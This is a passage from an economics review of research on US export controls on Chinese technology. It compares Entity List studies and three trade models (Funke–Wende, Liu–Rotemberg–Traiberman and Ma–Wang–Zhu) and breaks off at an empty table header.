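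Hayakawa and Yang, however, matched publicly traded companies by productivity, capital per worker, state ownership and past subsidies, and detected no significant change in research spending. Their estimates probably rule out a rise of more than about 4 per cent in the year a company was added to the Entity List.

| Study | Companies and years | Comparison group | Change at named companies |
|---|---|---|---|
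| Cao and colleagues | Companies with patents, 2006–2021 | Matched by patent history | Patents −9.9%; weighted by citations −14.0% |
| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | Traded manufacturers, 2015–2023 | All other traded manufacturers | Applications +28%; quick-grant share −3.6 to −3.9 points |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Traded manufacturers and IT companies, 2015–2022 | Matched by productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies | Research spending: no significant change |
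| Hu and colleagues | Traded manufacturers, 2013–2022 | Other traded manufacturers | Research intensity +16.6% |

Studies disagree about research partly because they measure different outcomes. Research intensity rises if a company shrinks and its research budget stays the same. Hayakawa and Yang estimate that named companies' total assets fell by about 6 per cent, and they suggest that this explains the earlier results. But a 6 per cent fall in assets would raise the ratio of research to assets by only about 6 per cent, and the estimated fall disappears when they use a different method. The comparison group probably matters more. Washington tends to name productive companies with large subsidies, and these companies might have expanded their research faster than ordinary manufacturers even if they had not been named.

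The conflict over patents is harder to explain. Timing does not seem to be the reason, because *Trading Quality for Quantity?* still shows a 24 per cent rise in applications when it leaves out the years after 2021. Matching is not enough to explain it either, since Anwar and colleagues also used matched companies and found an increase.

A likelier reason is that the studies cover different companies. Huawei is privately held, so samples of publicly traded companies leave it out. Those samples include many subsidiaries of state groups, some of which may have had few American partners to lose. In the World Bank data, named companies without American co-inventors increased their patenting, so a sample with more such companies would show a smaller fall or even a rise. Researchers could test this by counting the traded companies' American co-inventors.

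The treatment also varies within each study. When these studies were done, the licence requirement did not automatically extend to a named company's subsidiaries, yet all three studies with detailed methods count at least some unnamed affiliates as sanctioned. Some of these affiliates may have kept buying American goods, so including them probably pulls the estimates towards zero.

The listing can also affect the unnamed competitors that serve as the comparison group. If it scares American partners away from the whole field, the competitors' patents fall too, and the study understates the damage. The study overstates the damage if competitors win the named company's customers and do more research as a result.

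All this makes the Entity List results hard to compare with the 41 per cent rise in patenting that Liu and colleagues estimated for the 2007 rule. The importers in that study lost access to some products, but they could still buy other American goods and work with American inventors. The October 2022 chip controls combine features of both policies, since they restrict products for the whole country and cut certain factories off from American help.

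### How much of the response is subsidy?

Subsidies can distort these estimates. Companies that already received larger subsidies were more likely to be named, according to Hayakawa and Yang. If those subsidies were also raising their patent output, a simple comparison would wrongly attribute that growth to the Entity List. Matching companies by past subsidies reduces this bias, but neither Cao and colleagues nor *Trading Quality for Quantity?* did so.

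Subsidies also rose by roughly a quarter after a company was named. Here the subsidies are part of the policy's effect, because Beijing was responding to the American decision. An estimate that includes them can correctly describe what happened to named companies without showing that losing American inputs made them more inventive. The rise was concentrated in the year of the listing and among companies facing a presumption of denial. Companies whose licences the bureau reviewed case by case built up their inventories instead, though the sample has too few of them to say much about their research.

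The extra subsidies were probably too small to explain a large increase in research. On average in Hayakawa and Yang's data, a typical company received about one yuan in subsidies for every five it spent on research, if the data record subsidies in thousands of yuan. Raising the subsidy by a quarter would then add about 5 per cent to the research budget, even if the company spent the whole increase on research. But filing a patent costs far less than making a major invention, so the same money could pay for many more applications. Company accounts may also omit other help, such as cheap loans and government orders.

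Even a correct estimate of the Entity List's effect on named companies would not measure its effect on Chinese innovation as a whole. If a named company uses state money to hire engineers from its competitors, it files more patents and they file fewer. A difference-in-differences study that uses those competitors as the comparison group would count both changes as a gain from the Entity List, although the country might have gained nothing.

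## The Funke–Wende model: a ban on chip varieties with research left out

Funke and Wende (2022), in *Modeling semiconductor export restrictions and the US-China trade conflict*, built an early general equilibrium model of the chip controls, which adds up gains and losses across the whole economy. In their simulations, a ban on selling advanced chips to China lowers Chinese GDP by up to 1.1 per cent but raises the revenue of Chinese companies that make simpler chips. No company in the model does research, so these results describe trade and production with technology held fixed.

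Funke and Wende's abstract for a Bank of Finland seminar, *Semiconductors and the US-China Trade Conflict* (2022), dates from early September, a month before the October rule introduced country-wide controls. It already reports that a ban lowers Chinese GDP, harms the United States much less and benefits other countries.

### Three regions and five industries

Funke and Wende divide the world into the United States, China and everyone else, with five industries:

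- cutting-edge chips;
- lower-grade chips;
- other intermediate goods, which are parts and materials that manufacturers buy from one another;
- high-tech final goods;
- low-tech final goods.

Each company sells its own version of a product, which economists call a variety. Buyers regard the varieties as similar but not identical, so a company can charge more than its costs but loses customers if it charges too much.

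In the Funke–Wende model, companies outside the chip industries differ in productivity, as in Marc Melitz's 2003 trade model. Only the most productive can export profitably. When trade conditions change, workers move to more productive companies and the least productive close, so an industry's average productivity can rise even if no company improves.

In the model, all chip companies are equally productive and would export if governments allowed it. Buyers can replace one company's product with another's more easily in the lower-grade chip industry than in the cutting-edge one. A maker of washing machines, for example, can often find another simple control chip, while an AI developer has few alternatives to a leading GPU.

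This division roughly fits where companies made chips at the time. According to Federal Reserve (2025) data running to the third quarter of 2023, China had 30 per cent of world capacity for chips at 28 nanometres and above. It had none of the capacity in the most advanced group, where Taiwan had 52 per cent, South Korea 18 per cent and the United States 15 per cent. But cutting-edge chips in the model differ from lower-grade ones only in having fewer close substitutes. They are not faster, so the model leaves out the main thing Chinese AI developers lose, computing power per chip.

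In the model, more companies enter an industry when expected profits rise, and when profits fall, fewer enter and the total shrinks. The simulations track these changes quarter by quarter, so they can separate the immediate effect of a ban from its effect once companies have had time to enter or leave.

### Why a ban is not a tariff

Funke and Wende model export controls by removing a share of the chip varieties from the Chinese market. Many trade models instead represent any restriction as a tariff, a tax that makes foreign goods more expensive, but under a tariff buyers can still get every variety if they pay enough.

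A standard formula gives the cost of losing varieties. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between varieties when relative prices change. If *n* varieties all sell at price *p*, the price index is

*P* = *p* × *n*^(−1/(σ−1))

The price index is the cost of obtaining a fixed amount of benefit from chips. It falls as *n* grows, because a wider range lets buyers find chips that suit their products better. If 80 per cent of the varieties disappear, the index rises by a factor of 0.2^(−1/(σ−1)), even though no seller has raised a price. The table shows the size of this variety effect for two invented elasticities, alongside the effect of a 400 per cent tariff on every variety.

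| Policy | Price index when σ = 3 (hard to replace) | Price index when σ = 8 (easy to replace) |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ban on 50% of varieties | 1.41 | 1.10 |
| Ban on 80% of varieties | 2.24 | 1.26 |
| Ban on 95% of varieties | 4.47 | 1.53 |
| 400% tariff on all varieties | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Suppose a Chinese manufacturer has $1,000 to spend on chips that cost $100 each. Without restrictions it buys ten. After a ban on 80 per cent of varieties it can still buy ten, but from a much narrower range. If σ is 3, those ten chips are worth as much to the manufacturer as 4.5 chips chosen from the full range. If σ is 8, they are worth about eight.

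A 400 per cent tariff raises the price of each chip from $100 to $500, so the same budget buys two chips instead of ten, a fall of 80 per cent. Funke and Wende use this calculation to choose a tariff comparable to an 80 per cent ban. The calculation assumes a fixed budget. If the higher price led buyers to spend less on these chips and more on other suppliers' products, the quantity would fall further. With a demand elasticity of 2, for example, it would fall by 96 per cent.

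The policies also differ in who gets the money. Of the $1,000 spent under the tariff, $200 goes to the chip companies and $800 goes to the government that levies it. Here that is the exporting country's government, so the revenue leaves China. If Beijing taxed the imports itself, it would keep the revenue. A ban raises no revenue for any government, but the exporters that can still sell to China gain customers from those that cannot.

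In the simulations, Chinese GDP falls by about the same amount whether the rest of the world uses a ban or a tariff. China loses varieties under the ban and income to foreign treasuries under the tariff, and Funke and Wende find that the two losses are roughly equal. This result depends on the model's parameter values. In the simple example above, an 80 per cent ban and a 400 per cent tariff raise the price index equally only if σ is 2. The ban raises it more than the tariff if σ is lower, and less if σ is higher.

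### The simulated loss to China

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the simulation with a tariff combines an American ban with a tariff imposed by other countries.

| Policy | Change in Chinese GDP |
|---|---|
| US bans 50% of its chip varieties | About −0.3% |
| US bans 80% of its chip varieties | Just over −0.6% |
| US and the rest of the world ban 80% of cutting-edge varieties | Almost −1.1% |
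| US bans 80% of its varieties; the rest of the world levies a 400% tariff | About the same as the joint ban |

The figure for the joint ban refers to the year after it begins. China's GDP was about $18 trillion in 2022, so 1.1 per cent is roughly $200 billion a year. An economy growing at 5 per cent a year adds that much output in under three months.

The loss from an American ban roughly doubles when its coverage rises from 50 to 80 per cent of chip varieties, although that is only 60 per cent more varieties. In the price index formula, too, losing one more variety hurts more when few are left. Small exemptions from a nearly complete ban can therefore greatly reduce its effect.

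Funke and Wende simulate two levels of coverage because nobody knew how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Licensing decisions had varied widely. The Bureau of Industry and Security denied 0.5 per cent of applications by value to export software and technology to China in 2020 and 53.4 per cent in 2021. It also gave TSMC and SK Hynix one-year exemptions from the October 2022 controls.

### What allied participation adds

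China loses roughly three quarters more from the joint ban than from an American ban with the same 80 per cent coverage. When the United States acts alone, Chinese buyers replace part of what they lost by turning to suppliers elsewhere, an effect known as trade diversion. If the other suppliers withdraw too, the remaining options are worse.

Allied governments have a reason not to join the ban, however. In the simulations, an American ban increases cutting-edge chip production in the rest of the world, whereas a joint ban reduces chip profits and the number of chip companies there. South Korea did not see the predicted gain; Cho (2024) found that its chip exports fell after October 2022. The United States has more to gain from cooperation. The seminar abstract suggests that the American loss is largest when the United States acts alone, as we would expect if foreign companies take over the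 sales.

It is unclear which simulation is closest to the actual policy, because each chip in the model belongs to one region, while an Nvidia processor combines an American design with Taiwanese manufacturing and often South Korean memory. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can block the sale of many such chips without a new law in Taiwan or South Korea, so an American rule may work much like a joint ban for the most advanced processors. The American-only simulations are a better guide for chips that other countries can design and make without American technology.

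The shares of 50 and 80 per cent are also much too high for American chips as a whole, because the October 2022 rule did not restrict most ordinary chips. They are more plausible for cutting-edge chips, and Funke and Wende label their results charts as showing the effects of cutting-edge restrictions.

### Winners and losers among industries

American chip companies lose in every version of the model. If all varieties are equally important, banning 80 per cent of them directly removes 80 per cent of the industry's sales to China, although companies still allowed to export recover some of those sales. The industry then needs fewer workers, which lowers its costs and prices. At first, revenue falls by about the same percentage as prices, so output hardly changes. Output declines later, as lower profits reduce the number of American chip companies and varieties.

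Cheaper American chips raise revenue in the American high-tech goods industry. Revenue falls in the Chinese high-tech goods industry, which has lost access to many of the chips it needs. The ban therefore moves some high-tech manufacturing from China to the United States, but it also shrinks the American chip industry.

Chinese producers of lower-grade chips gain because some manufacturers replace the missing cutting-edge chips with simpler ones. More Chinese companies make and export lower-grade chips, and the industry's total revenue rises. But its export revenue falls, so the growth must come from sales inside China. Funke and Wende therefore conclude that the restrictions could strengthen the Chinese chip industry. The industry grows in size, but its companies make the same grade of chip as before, and no more efficiently.

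### What the model holds fixed

In the Funke–Wende model, a ban can change prices, wages, production, the number of companies and which ones export, but not what any company knows how to do. A Chinese producer of lower-grade chips cannot learn to make cutting-edge ones. An American company that loses a fifth of its revenue does not cut research spending, because the model does not include any.

In the Funke–Wende model, new companies widen the range of Chinese chips without improving the technology or making it cheaper for later companies to develop new varieties. After a ban, the number of Chinese chip companies therefore rises only until further entry is no longer profitable, then levels off. Some theories of economic growth do treat the creation of new varieties as research, but in those theories each variety adds to a stock of knowledge that makes the next one cheaper to develop, so growth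 can continue indefinitely.

The simulated bans also leave out chipmaking equipment, which the October 2022 controls restricted along with chips. A Chinese chip company in the model can expand whenever demand rises, but a real one might be unable to buy the machines it needs. The gain for Chinese producers therefore looks more certain in the model than it is, though less so for older chips, which depend less on restricted equipment.

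### Smuggling and slow substitution

Funke and Wende later relaxed some of these assumptions in *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia* (2025). Their new model adds companies in third countries that buy restricted goods and resell them to Russia. This is a form of leakage, in which controlled goods still reach the target country.

| Share of product categories under a ban | Banned varieties that reach Russia through resale | Long-run change in Russian GDP |
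|---|---|---|
| 19.1% | 67.7% | −0.609% |
| 44% | 76.2% | −1.491% |

The wider ban makes resale more attractive, so a larger share of banned varieties gets through. Russia's loss still grows by slightly more than the coverage does. Resold goods cost more than goods bought directly, so a ban can do damage even when many goods get around it. The 2022 chip model leaves out illegal resale, so it probably overestimates China's loss to the extent that smugglers can supply the banned chips.

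In the Russian simulations, penalties for resellers work best when they fall mainly on advanced goods. If every reseller's costs rise equally, the least efficient resellers leave the market, but the average price of resold goods hardly changes. If the same average cost increase is concentrated on high-tech goods, the average price rises and Russia buys less.

The Russia model also allows substitution to become easier over time. Buyers have few alternatives at first, so the initial loss is larger than with a constant elasticity. The extra loss fades as buyers find new suppliers and routes. This effect could be large for chips. In the earlier example, an 80 per cent ban multiplies the price index by 2.24 when σ is 3, but by only 1.26 if σ later rises to 8.

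Rising elasticities can represent the result of successful Chinese research, since better domestic chips would make foreign ones easier to replace. But Funke and Wende set in advance how fast the elasticities rise, so in the model a stricter ban does not prompt a harder search for substitutes, and losing access to foreign machines does not slow the search.

### Which results could change if companies did research

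This criticism has little bearing on the fall in Chinese GDP during the first year, because new chip technology takes years to develop. The long-run loss is less certain, since even a small change in the growth rate would eventually have a larger effect on GDP. If a ban did not lower GDP at first but cut China's annual growth from 5.0 to 4.9 per cent, GDP after about twelve years would be 1.1 per cent lower than without the ban. That is the same loss as in the joint-ban simulation, and the gap would keep widening. If the ban instead raised growth by a tenth of a percentage point, it would cancel a 1.1 per cent loss in about the same time.

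The simulated changes in revenue suggest where research might rise or fall. Chinese lower-grade chip companies sell more at home, so the market-size effect would encourage them to invest in better products, and some might eventually enter the cutting-edge market. That would reduce China's loss and take customers from the foreign suppliers that gained from an American-only ban. Chinese high-tech manufacturers would probably do less research because they lose both revenue and the use of foreign chips.

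Leaving out research probably understates the damage to American chip companies. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) estimates that a complete break in the chip trade with China could cut the American industry's research spending by about 24 per cent, or $14 billion. The existing controls are much less drastic, but Bloomfield and Gordon's argument about lost Chinese orders applies to smaller losses too. If research spending falls, American high-tech manufacturers could lose some of the advantage they gain in the simulation, because the chips they buy would be cheaper at first but improve more slowly.

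## The Liu–Rotemberg–Traiberman model: partial and complete damage to a rival's industry

Funke and Wende's model leaves out the controls on chipmaking equipment, which make foreign chip factories less productive. In *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024) define sabotage as any measure designed to lower another country's productivity. They ask when it raises real income, or what people can buy with their earnings, in the country that carries it out. In their calculations for semiconductors, partly damaging foreign production makes Americans poorer, while destroying it makes them richer.

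### Which country makes each good

The model builds on Dornbusch, Fischer and Samuelson (1977), *Comparative Advantage, Trade, and Payments in a Ricardian Model with a Continuum*. It has two countries, Home and Foreign, and a continuum of goods, meaning so many that each is a negligible part of the economy. Labour is the only input. As in David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, the countries trade because their relative productivity differs from one good to another.

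Suppose a good takes *h* hours of work per unit in Home and *f* hours in Foreign. Home makes it more cheaply if *f*/*h* exceeds ω, the ratio of Home's wage to Foreign's. If Home's wage is twice Foreign's, Home makes the goods in which its workers are more than twice as productive as Foreign's and imports the rest.

The relative wage depends in turn on how many goods each country makes. If people spend equally on all goods and Home makes a share *k* of them, Home spends 1 − *k* of its income on imports and Foreign spends *k* of its income on Home's goods. Trade balances when

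ω(1 − *k*) = ℓ*k*

where ℓ is the number of Foreign workers for each Home worker. With three Foreign workers per Home worker and *k* at 40 per cent, Home's wage is twice Foreign's. If Home takes over more goods, its relative wage has to rise. Its terms of trade then improve, because its exports become more expensive relative to its imports.

### Three changes in foreign productivity

Home's government can change how many hours Foreign needs to make a small group of goods that Home imports. Let *z* be the factor by which those hours change and ε the share of spending that goes to these goods.

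If *z* is below 1, Foreign becomes more productive, which Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman call technology transfer. Home pays less for the goods and its relative wage doesn't change, so it gains. If *z* is slightly above 1, the goods become more expensive but Foreign is still the cheaper producer. Home's relative wage again stays the same, because people in the model spend a fixed share of their income on each good. They buy fewer units for the same money, so trade still balances. In both cases Home's real income changes by approximately

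−ln *z* × ε

For example, if Foreign needs 20 per cent more labour to make goods worth 1 per cent of spending, Home loses about 0.18 per cent of its real income (ln 1.2 × 1 per cent).

The result jumps when Foreign's costs rise above Home's. Production then moves to Home, which now has more work than its labour force can do at the old wage. Its relative wage rises, and it hands over to Foreign a few goods that it was only just competitive in. Home still pays more for the damaged goods, but everything it continues to import is now cheaper relative to its wages. For complete damage, the change in real income is approximately

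ε × [1/((1 + θ)(1 − Φ)) − ln *c*]

Here θ is the trade elasticity, Φ is the share of Home's spending that goes to imports, and *c* is Home's cost of making the damaged goods divided by Foreign's original cost. The table gives an invented example in which the damaged goods make up 1 per cent of spending and cost 30 per cent more to make in Home. The two countries are the same size, each makes half of all goods, and θ is 4.

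| Change in the labour Foreign needs | Who makes the goods | Change in Home's real income |
|---|---|---|
| −20% | Foreign | +0.22% |
| +20% | Foreign | −0.18% |
| +29% | Foreign | −0.25% |
| +60%, or production becomes impossible | Home | +0.14% |

Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman note in their slides on the paper that a large economy gains from imposing a small tariff but loses from doing a small amount of damage to a rival's industry.

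Complete damage is not always worthwhile either. In this example, it raises Home's income only if Home's costs are less than about 49 per cent above Foreign's. If the gap is between about 19 and 49 per cent, Home would gain more from a technology transfer that cut Foreign's labour needs by 20 per cent. The best targets are therefore goods that Home can make almost as cheaply as Foreign.

### When foreign progress hurts

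Economists had known for decades that a country can lose from its trading partner's progress, and the case for sabotage reverses that argument. Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, used simple arithmetic to show that the effect of Chinese progress on the United States depends on which industry improves. Americans gain from cheaper imports if China becomes more productive at making goods it already exports, but they can lose if it improves at making goods the United States produces for itself or exports.

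One of Samuelson's examples has three goods. The United States makes the first, China makes the second and both make the third. China's productivity in the third good then doubles, which ends American production of it. All American workers now make the first good, while some Chinese workers move from the second to the third. The first good becomes more plentiful and the second scarcer, so a unit of the first buys half as much of the second as before. World output rises by 19 per cent, but American real income falls by 20.6 per cent. Reversing China's advance would raise American income by 26 per cent and shrink world output by 16 per cent. Samuelson did not conclude that countries should protect themselves, and warned that a democracy that tried might end up "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot".

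Ralph Gomory and William Baumol reached a similar conclusion in *Global Trade and Conflicting National Interests*. In the opening chapter, reprinted in the Wilson Center's *New Thinking in International Trade* (2009), they argue that a rich country gains from a poor partner's progress up to a turning point, after which the partner's new industries come at the rich country's expense. Their model allows for industries with high start-up costs, where an established producer can keep its lead for years. They advised rich countries to compete vigorously. At the 2006 conference recorded in the Wilson Center volume, the economist Phillip Swagel accepted the theory but argued that China's rise had in practice benefited American consumers through lower prices.

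### The calculation for semiconductors

In the basic model each good comes from only one country, but the United States both imports and exports chips. Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman therefore add trade costs, different spending on each industry, and American and foreign versions of each product that buyers regard as imperfect substitutes. The change in American real income becomes approximately

β × [Δ(*R* + 1)/*D* − ln(1 + Δ/(1 − *m*))/(σ − 1)]

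The first term in the brackets is the gain from better terms of trade, and the second is the loss from dearer chips. The symbols are:

- β, the share of American spending that goes to chips, 0.5 per cent;
- *m*, the share of its chips that the United States imports, 57 per cent;
- Δ, the part of that 57 per cent that moves to American producers;
- σ, the elasticity of substitution between American and foreign chips, 3.22;
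- *R*, the spending that foreign buyers move to American chips for each dollar that American buyers move;
- *D*, which grows with the trade elasticity and limits the rise in American wages.

*R* and *D* depend on three more statistics: the United States' share of world output (23 per cent), its imports as a share of its gross output (7.7 per cent), and the share of its chips that the rest of the world buys from the United States (9 per cent). The paper uses two conventional values for the trade elasticity, 2 and 4, which give a *D* of 4.8 and 8.6 respectively.

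Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman plot their results as curves. Putting their inputs into the formula gives these values:

| Result | Trade elasticity of 2 | Trade elasticity of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete damage | +0.19% of US real income | +0.02% |
| Worst case of partial damage | −0.03% | −0.07% |
| Share of chip imports that must move to US producers to break even | About 71% | About 97% |

Partial damage loses money because few foreign customers switch to American chips when the damage is slight. *R* is only about 1.1 at that point, but it reaches 5.3 when foreign production disappears and the whole world has to buy American chips.

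The same method gives a gain from complete damage in every industry the paper examines except fishing, which shows a loss only at the higher elasticity. For computers, electronics and optical products, the gain is 0.21 to 0.56 per cent of real income if the industry makes up 1 per cent of spending. Such uniform gains are a reason for caution, since they depend on other countries not responding to the destruction of their industries.

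### Damage to China is not damage to the rest of the world

"Foreign" here means every country except the United States. Complete damage would therefore destroy chipmaking in China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe, including the factories that make Nvidia's processors. Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman put China's share of the world chip market at 22 per cent. Destroying the Chinese industry alone would probably resemble partial damage, and much of the lost production would move to Taiwan or South Korea instead of the United States.

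The gain also depends on exports. When foreign production disappears, about 84 per cent of the terms-of-trade gain in the formula comes from foreign customers switching to American chips. Without that part, the loss from higher prices would outweigh the remaining gain at both elasticities. But the actual controls bar American companies from selling many of their best chips to China, so they block some of the sales that make complete damage profitable in the model.

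Treating all chips as one industry may hide large differences in cost. The formula derives the cost gap from trade, and the United States appears fairly competitive because it makes 43 per cent of the chips it uses. If it imported 90 per cent of a certain type of chip, and the formula's other inputs were unchanged, even complete damage would lower American income at both elasticities.

None of these figures measures security. The paper treats the controls partly as industrial policy and cites Jake Sullivan's call for them to be "comprehensive". But in the passage reproduced in the slides, Sullivan gives a military aim, saying that such controls could "degrade their battlefield capabilities". A partial cut that costs Americans money could still delay a Chinese weapon, and a government might consider the delay worth the cost. A policy that raised American income could also leave China's armed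 forces no weaker.

### If the target responds with research

The model is static, so it compares the economy before and after the damage but doesn't cover the years between. Foreign does not retaliate, and the damage costs Home nothing to inflict. Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman acknowledge these limits. They also leave out learning by producing, which they say would give Home another reason to damage a rival's industry.

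Research in the target country could work against Home. The following sequence is an inference from the model, not a result of the paper, and uses the earlier example in which Home's costs are 30 per cent above Foreign's.

1. A control raises the labour Foreign needs by 60 per cent. Production moves to Home, whose real income rises by 0.14 per cent.
2. Foreign's government pays for research into the lost products, or reserves its domestic market for local firms so that they have a reason to do the research themselves.
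3. The research cuts the labour Foreign needs by a quarter, which leaves it 20 per cent above the original level.
4. Foreign is again cheaper than Home, so production moves back and Home's relative wage returns to its old level.
5. Home now pays 20 per cent more for these goods than before the control, and its real income is 0.18 per cent lower than if it had done nothing.

In the example, production moves back once research has cut labour needs by about 19 per cent, before Foreign has recovered all its lost technology. The semiconductor result is even more fragile if the trade elasticity is 4, because the American gain disappears once foreign producers win back about 3 per cent of the American sales they lost. At an elasticity of 2, they would have to win back about 29 per cent.

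The loss need not be permanent. If research eventually made Foreign more productive than it was before the control, Home would gain from cheaper imports. But if the new skills spread to goods that Home exports, Home could suffer the kind of loss Samuelson described. A temporary gain may also be worth having. In the example, the gain from five years of complete damage would offset nearly four years of the later loss.

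The control might also prevent the recovery by taking away the machines, software and foreign partners that researchers need. Foreign's costs could then stay above Home's permanently. The model cannot show which outcome is more likely because productivity changes only when Home's government changes it. Economists can add research to this framework. Taylor's *'Quality ladders' and Ricardian trade* extended the 1977 model in the early 1990s to include endogenous growth, with industries that differ in their opportunities for innovation.

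## The Ma–Wang–Zhu model: research incentives and imported knowledge together

Technology is fixed in Funke and Wende's model, and in the Liu–Rotemberg–Traiberman model it changes only when a government damages it. In *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025) let technology depend on how much research each country does and how much knowledge arrives with its imports. Their model therefore includes both the market-size effect of an export control and its effect on knowledge diffusion. In the simulations, the knowledge China loses usually outweighs the research it gains, and real income falls in both countries.

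### How sales pay for research

The model covers 18 economies, one of which is the rest of the world, and 23 sectors. Each sector contains many products, and buyers get each product from the cheapest supplier. The share of country *n*'s spending in a sector that goes to country *i* is

λ(*i*,*n*) = *T*(*i*) × [*c*(*i*) × κ(*i*,*n*)]^(−θ) / *S*(*n*)

*T* is the supplier's technology, *c* its cost of labour and materials, and κ the factor by which transport, tariffs and export taxes raise its price in country *n*. *S*(*n*) is the sum of the same expression over all suppliers, so the shares add up to one. The trade elasticity θ is 5.38 for computers, electronics and optical equipment. If two equally good suppliers split a market and one then faces a 10 per cent tax, its share drops from 50 to about 37 per cent.

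*T* overstates changes in productivity as engineers would measure it, because average costs are inversely proportional to *T*^(1/θ) rather than to *T*. In electronics, a 10 per cent rise in *T* lowers average costs by about 1.8 per cent.

The lowest-cost supplier of a product sets its price at its nearest competitor's cost and keeps the difference. On average, its profit is 1/(1 + θ) of sales after tax, or about 16 per cent in electronics. People move into research until the expected profit from new ideas just covers their wages. In the long run, an industry's research wages equal its profits, so research rises and falls with the industry's sales relative to wages (the market-size effect).

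Research has diminishing returns. *R* researchers produce ideas in proportion to *R*^ξ, and Ma and colleagues set ξ at 0.9, so doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of ideas by 87 per cent. Earlier studies put ξ at 0.5 to 0.6, but with a trade elasticity, θ, of about 4, whereas θ averages about 6 here. Research affects real income through ξ/θ, which is similar in both cases. But its effect on technology, *T*, depends on ξ itself, so technology responds more strongly to research when ξ is 0.9.

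### How imports carry knowledge

The diffusion part of the model adapts an idea from Francisco Buera and Ezra Oberfield's *The Global Diffusion of Ideas* (2020). A producer's new idea combines an original thought with an insight drawn from someone else's product. Producers who buy from more advanced suppliers get better insights, so trade affects what they invent. With a single sector and a constant population, the yearly addition to country *n*'s technology in the Ma–Wang–Zhu model is the sum, over all countries *i* including *n* itself, of

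*b*(*i*,*n*) × η(*i*,*n*)^ν × *a*(*i*) × *R*(*i*)^ξ

Here *a*(*i*) × *R*(*i*)^ξ is the flow of new ideas in country *i*, and η is the share of country *n*'s purchases that come from country *i*. The constant *b* covers influences other than trade, such as a common language. The exponent ν is the strength of trade-driven diffusion. If ν were zero, diffusion would not depend on trade. With ν between zero and one, a country learns most from its first purchases and less from each additional one.

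| Cut in purchases from a country | Knowledge still arriving if ν = 0.307 | Knowledge still arriving if ν = 0.507 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 70% |
| 90% | 49% | 31% |
| 99% | 24% | 10% |

A nearly complete control therefore leaves far more knowledge flowing than a complete one, and even modest leakage could preserve much of it.

In the full model, ideas also spread between sectors. A Chinese carmaker can learn from American electronics if the car industry buys electronic parts, so restrictions on a few sectors can lower the level of technology in others.

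### Estimating ν from patents

Researchers can't directly observe the knowledge a country gains through imports, so Ma and colleagues use patent citations to approximate it. They combine a database of about 120 million patent applications with trade data for 1975 to 2020. They estimate how much more often inventors in one country and sector cite another country's patents when their sector buys more of that country's goods. Separate constants for every exporting sector and every importing sector in each year remove the effects of, for example, a general boom in Chinese patenting.

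A simple correlation could still mislead, because a country that learns quickly from a partner may grow and then buy more from it. To isolate trade that changed for other reasons, the study uses two instruments, variables that shift trade but should not otherwise affect citations. One takes a country's exports to each destination in 1975 and scales them by the later growth of that destination's imports from all other countries. The other uses improvements in aircraft, which helped some pairs of countries more than others because their distances by air and sea differ, and some industries more than others because they depend more on air freight.

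| Method | All citations | Within an industry | Between industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no instrument | 0.268 | 0.128 | 0.172 |
| Least squares, import growth | 0.307 | 0.230 | 0.212 |
| Least squares, air transport | 0.326 | 0.232 | 0.230 |
| Poisson, no instrument | 0.478 | 0.249 | 0.266 |
| Poisson, import growth | 0.507 | 0.274 | 0.292 |
| Poisson, air transport | 0.490 | 0.232 | 0.275 |

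The Poisson method suits count data and gives more weight to large citation flows. Ma and colleagues use 0.307 in their simulations and name 0.507 as an alternative, but they report no simulation of the export controls that uses it.

Both numbers may be too high, because each is larger than the separate estimates for citations within industries and between industries. The likely reason is that industries buy more from themselves than from other industries and also cite themselves more, which strengthens the overall correlation without showing that trade caused the citations. The study's estimates of ν for individual sectors range from 0.08 to 0.25, with 0.20 for electronics.

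Citations are also an imperfect measure of learning. An inventor can read and cite an American patent without handling the product, and citations, like patent counts, miss unpatented know-how.

### Two equal countries

To show how the two effects interact, Ma and colleagues solve a simplified version with two identical countries and no trade costs. People spend a share α of their income on an industry that does research and the rest on a simple good that both countries make. One country, the sender, taxes its exports of the first industry's goods to the other country, the target. For a small tax of *e* log points, which is close to *e* per cent, the changes are:

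- research in the target: +*e* × (θ + α)/4
- research in the sender: −*e* × (2 + θ − α)/4
- technology in both countries: −*e* × ξ(1 − α)/4

Suppose θ is 5.38, as in electronics, ξ is 0.9 and α is 0.2. A tax of 10 log points then works as follows.

1. Buyers in the target switch to domestic products. The sender's share of their market falls by about 27 per cent, and the domestic share rises by the same proportion.
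2. The target's companies make half their sales at home, so they gain about 13.5 per cent from the switch. They also sell slightly more to the sender, whose households spend some of the tax revenue. Their research rises by about 14 per cent.
3. The sender's companies lose exports, and the tax takes part of what foreign buyers still pay. Their research falls by about 18 per cent.
4. Average research in the two countries therefore falls by 2 per cent. Each country gets half its knowledge from its own research and half from the other's, so technology in both falls by 0.9 × 2, or 1.8 per cent.

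In this case, the technology loss comes entirely from the fall in average research. The target buys fewer foreign goods and so learns less from them, but it learns more from its own producers. These two changes cancel for a small tax when the two sources of knowledge start out equal.

Average research falls because the tax moves money out of the industry. Buyers in the target country spend half their budget for these goods on imports, and the tax takes about a tenth of that, or 2.5 per cent of both countries' combined spending on the industry. The sender's households spend only a fifth of the revenue on the same goods, so combined spending on the industry falls by 2 per cent. The equations therefore imply that a control that made exports more costly without raising revenue would shift research from the sender to the target but, to a first approximation, would not change technology in either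 country.

Real income rises by about 0.9 per cent in the sender, which collects the tax, and falls by about 1.1 per cent in the target.

### Without diffusion, the sign reverses

If knowledge cannot cross borders, a country's technology depends only on its own research. The policy leads the target to do more research, so the target's technology rises and the sender's falls. In the previous example, the same policy lowered Chinese technology.

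With free trade and ξ at 0.9, the rise is implausibly large, at about 14 per cent for a 1 per cent tax. Better technology increases sales, which pay for more research, and returns diminish so slowly that the gains compound. With ξ at 0.5, the rise is 1.5 per cent.

In a more realistic case, trade costs are high enough that each country makes 90 per cent of the goods it buys. Solving the paper's equations for this case, with ν at 0.307, gives the following effects of a 10 per cent tax.

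| | With diffusion | Without diffusion |
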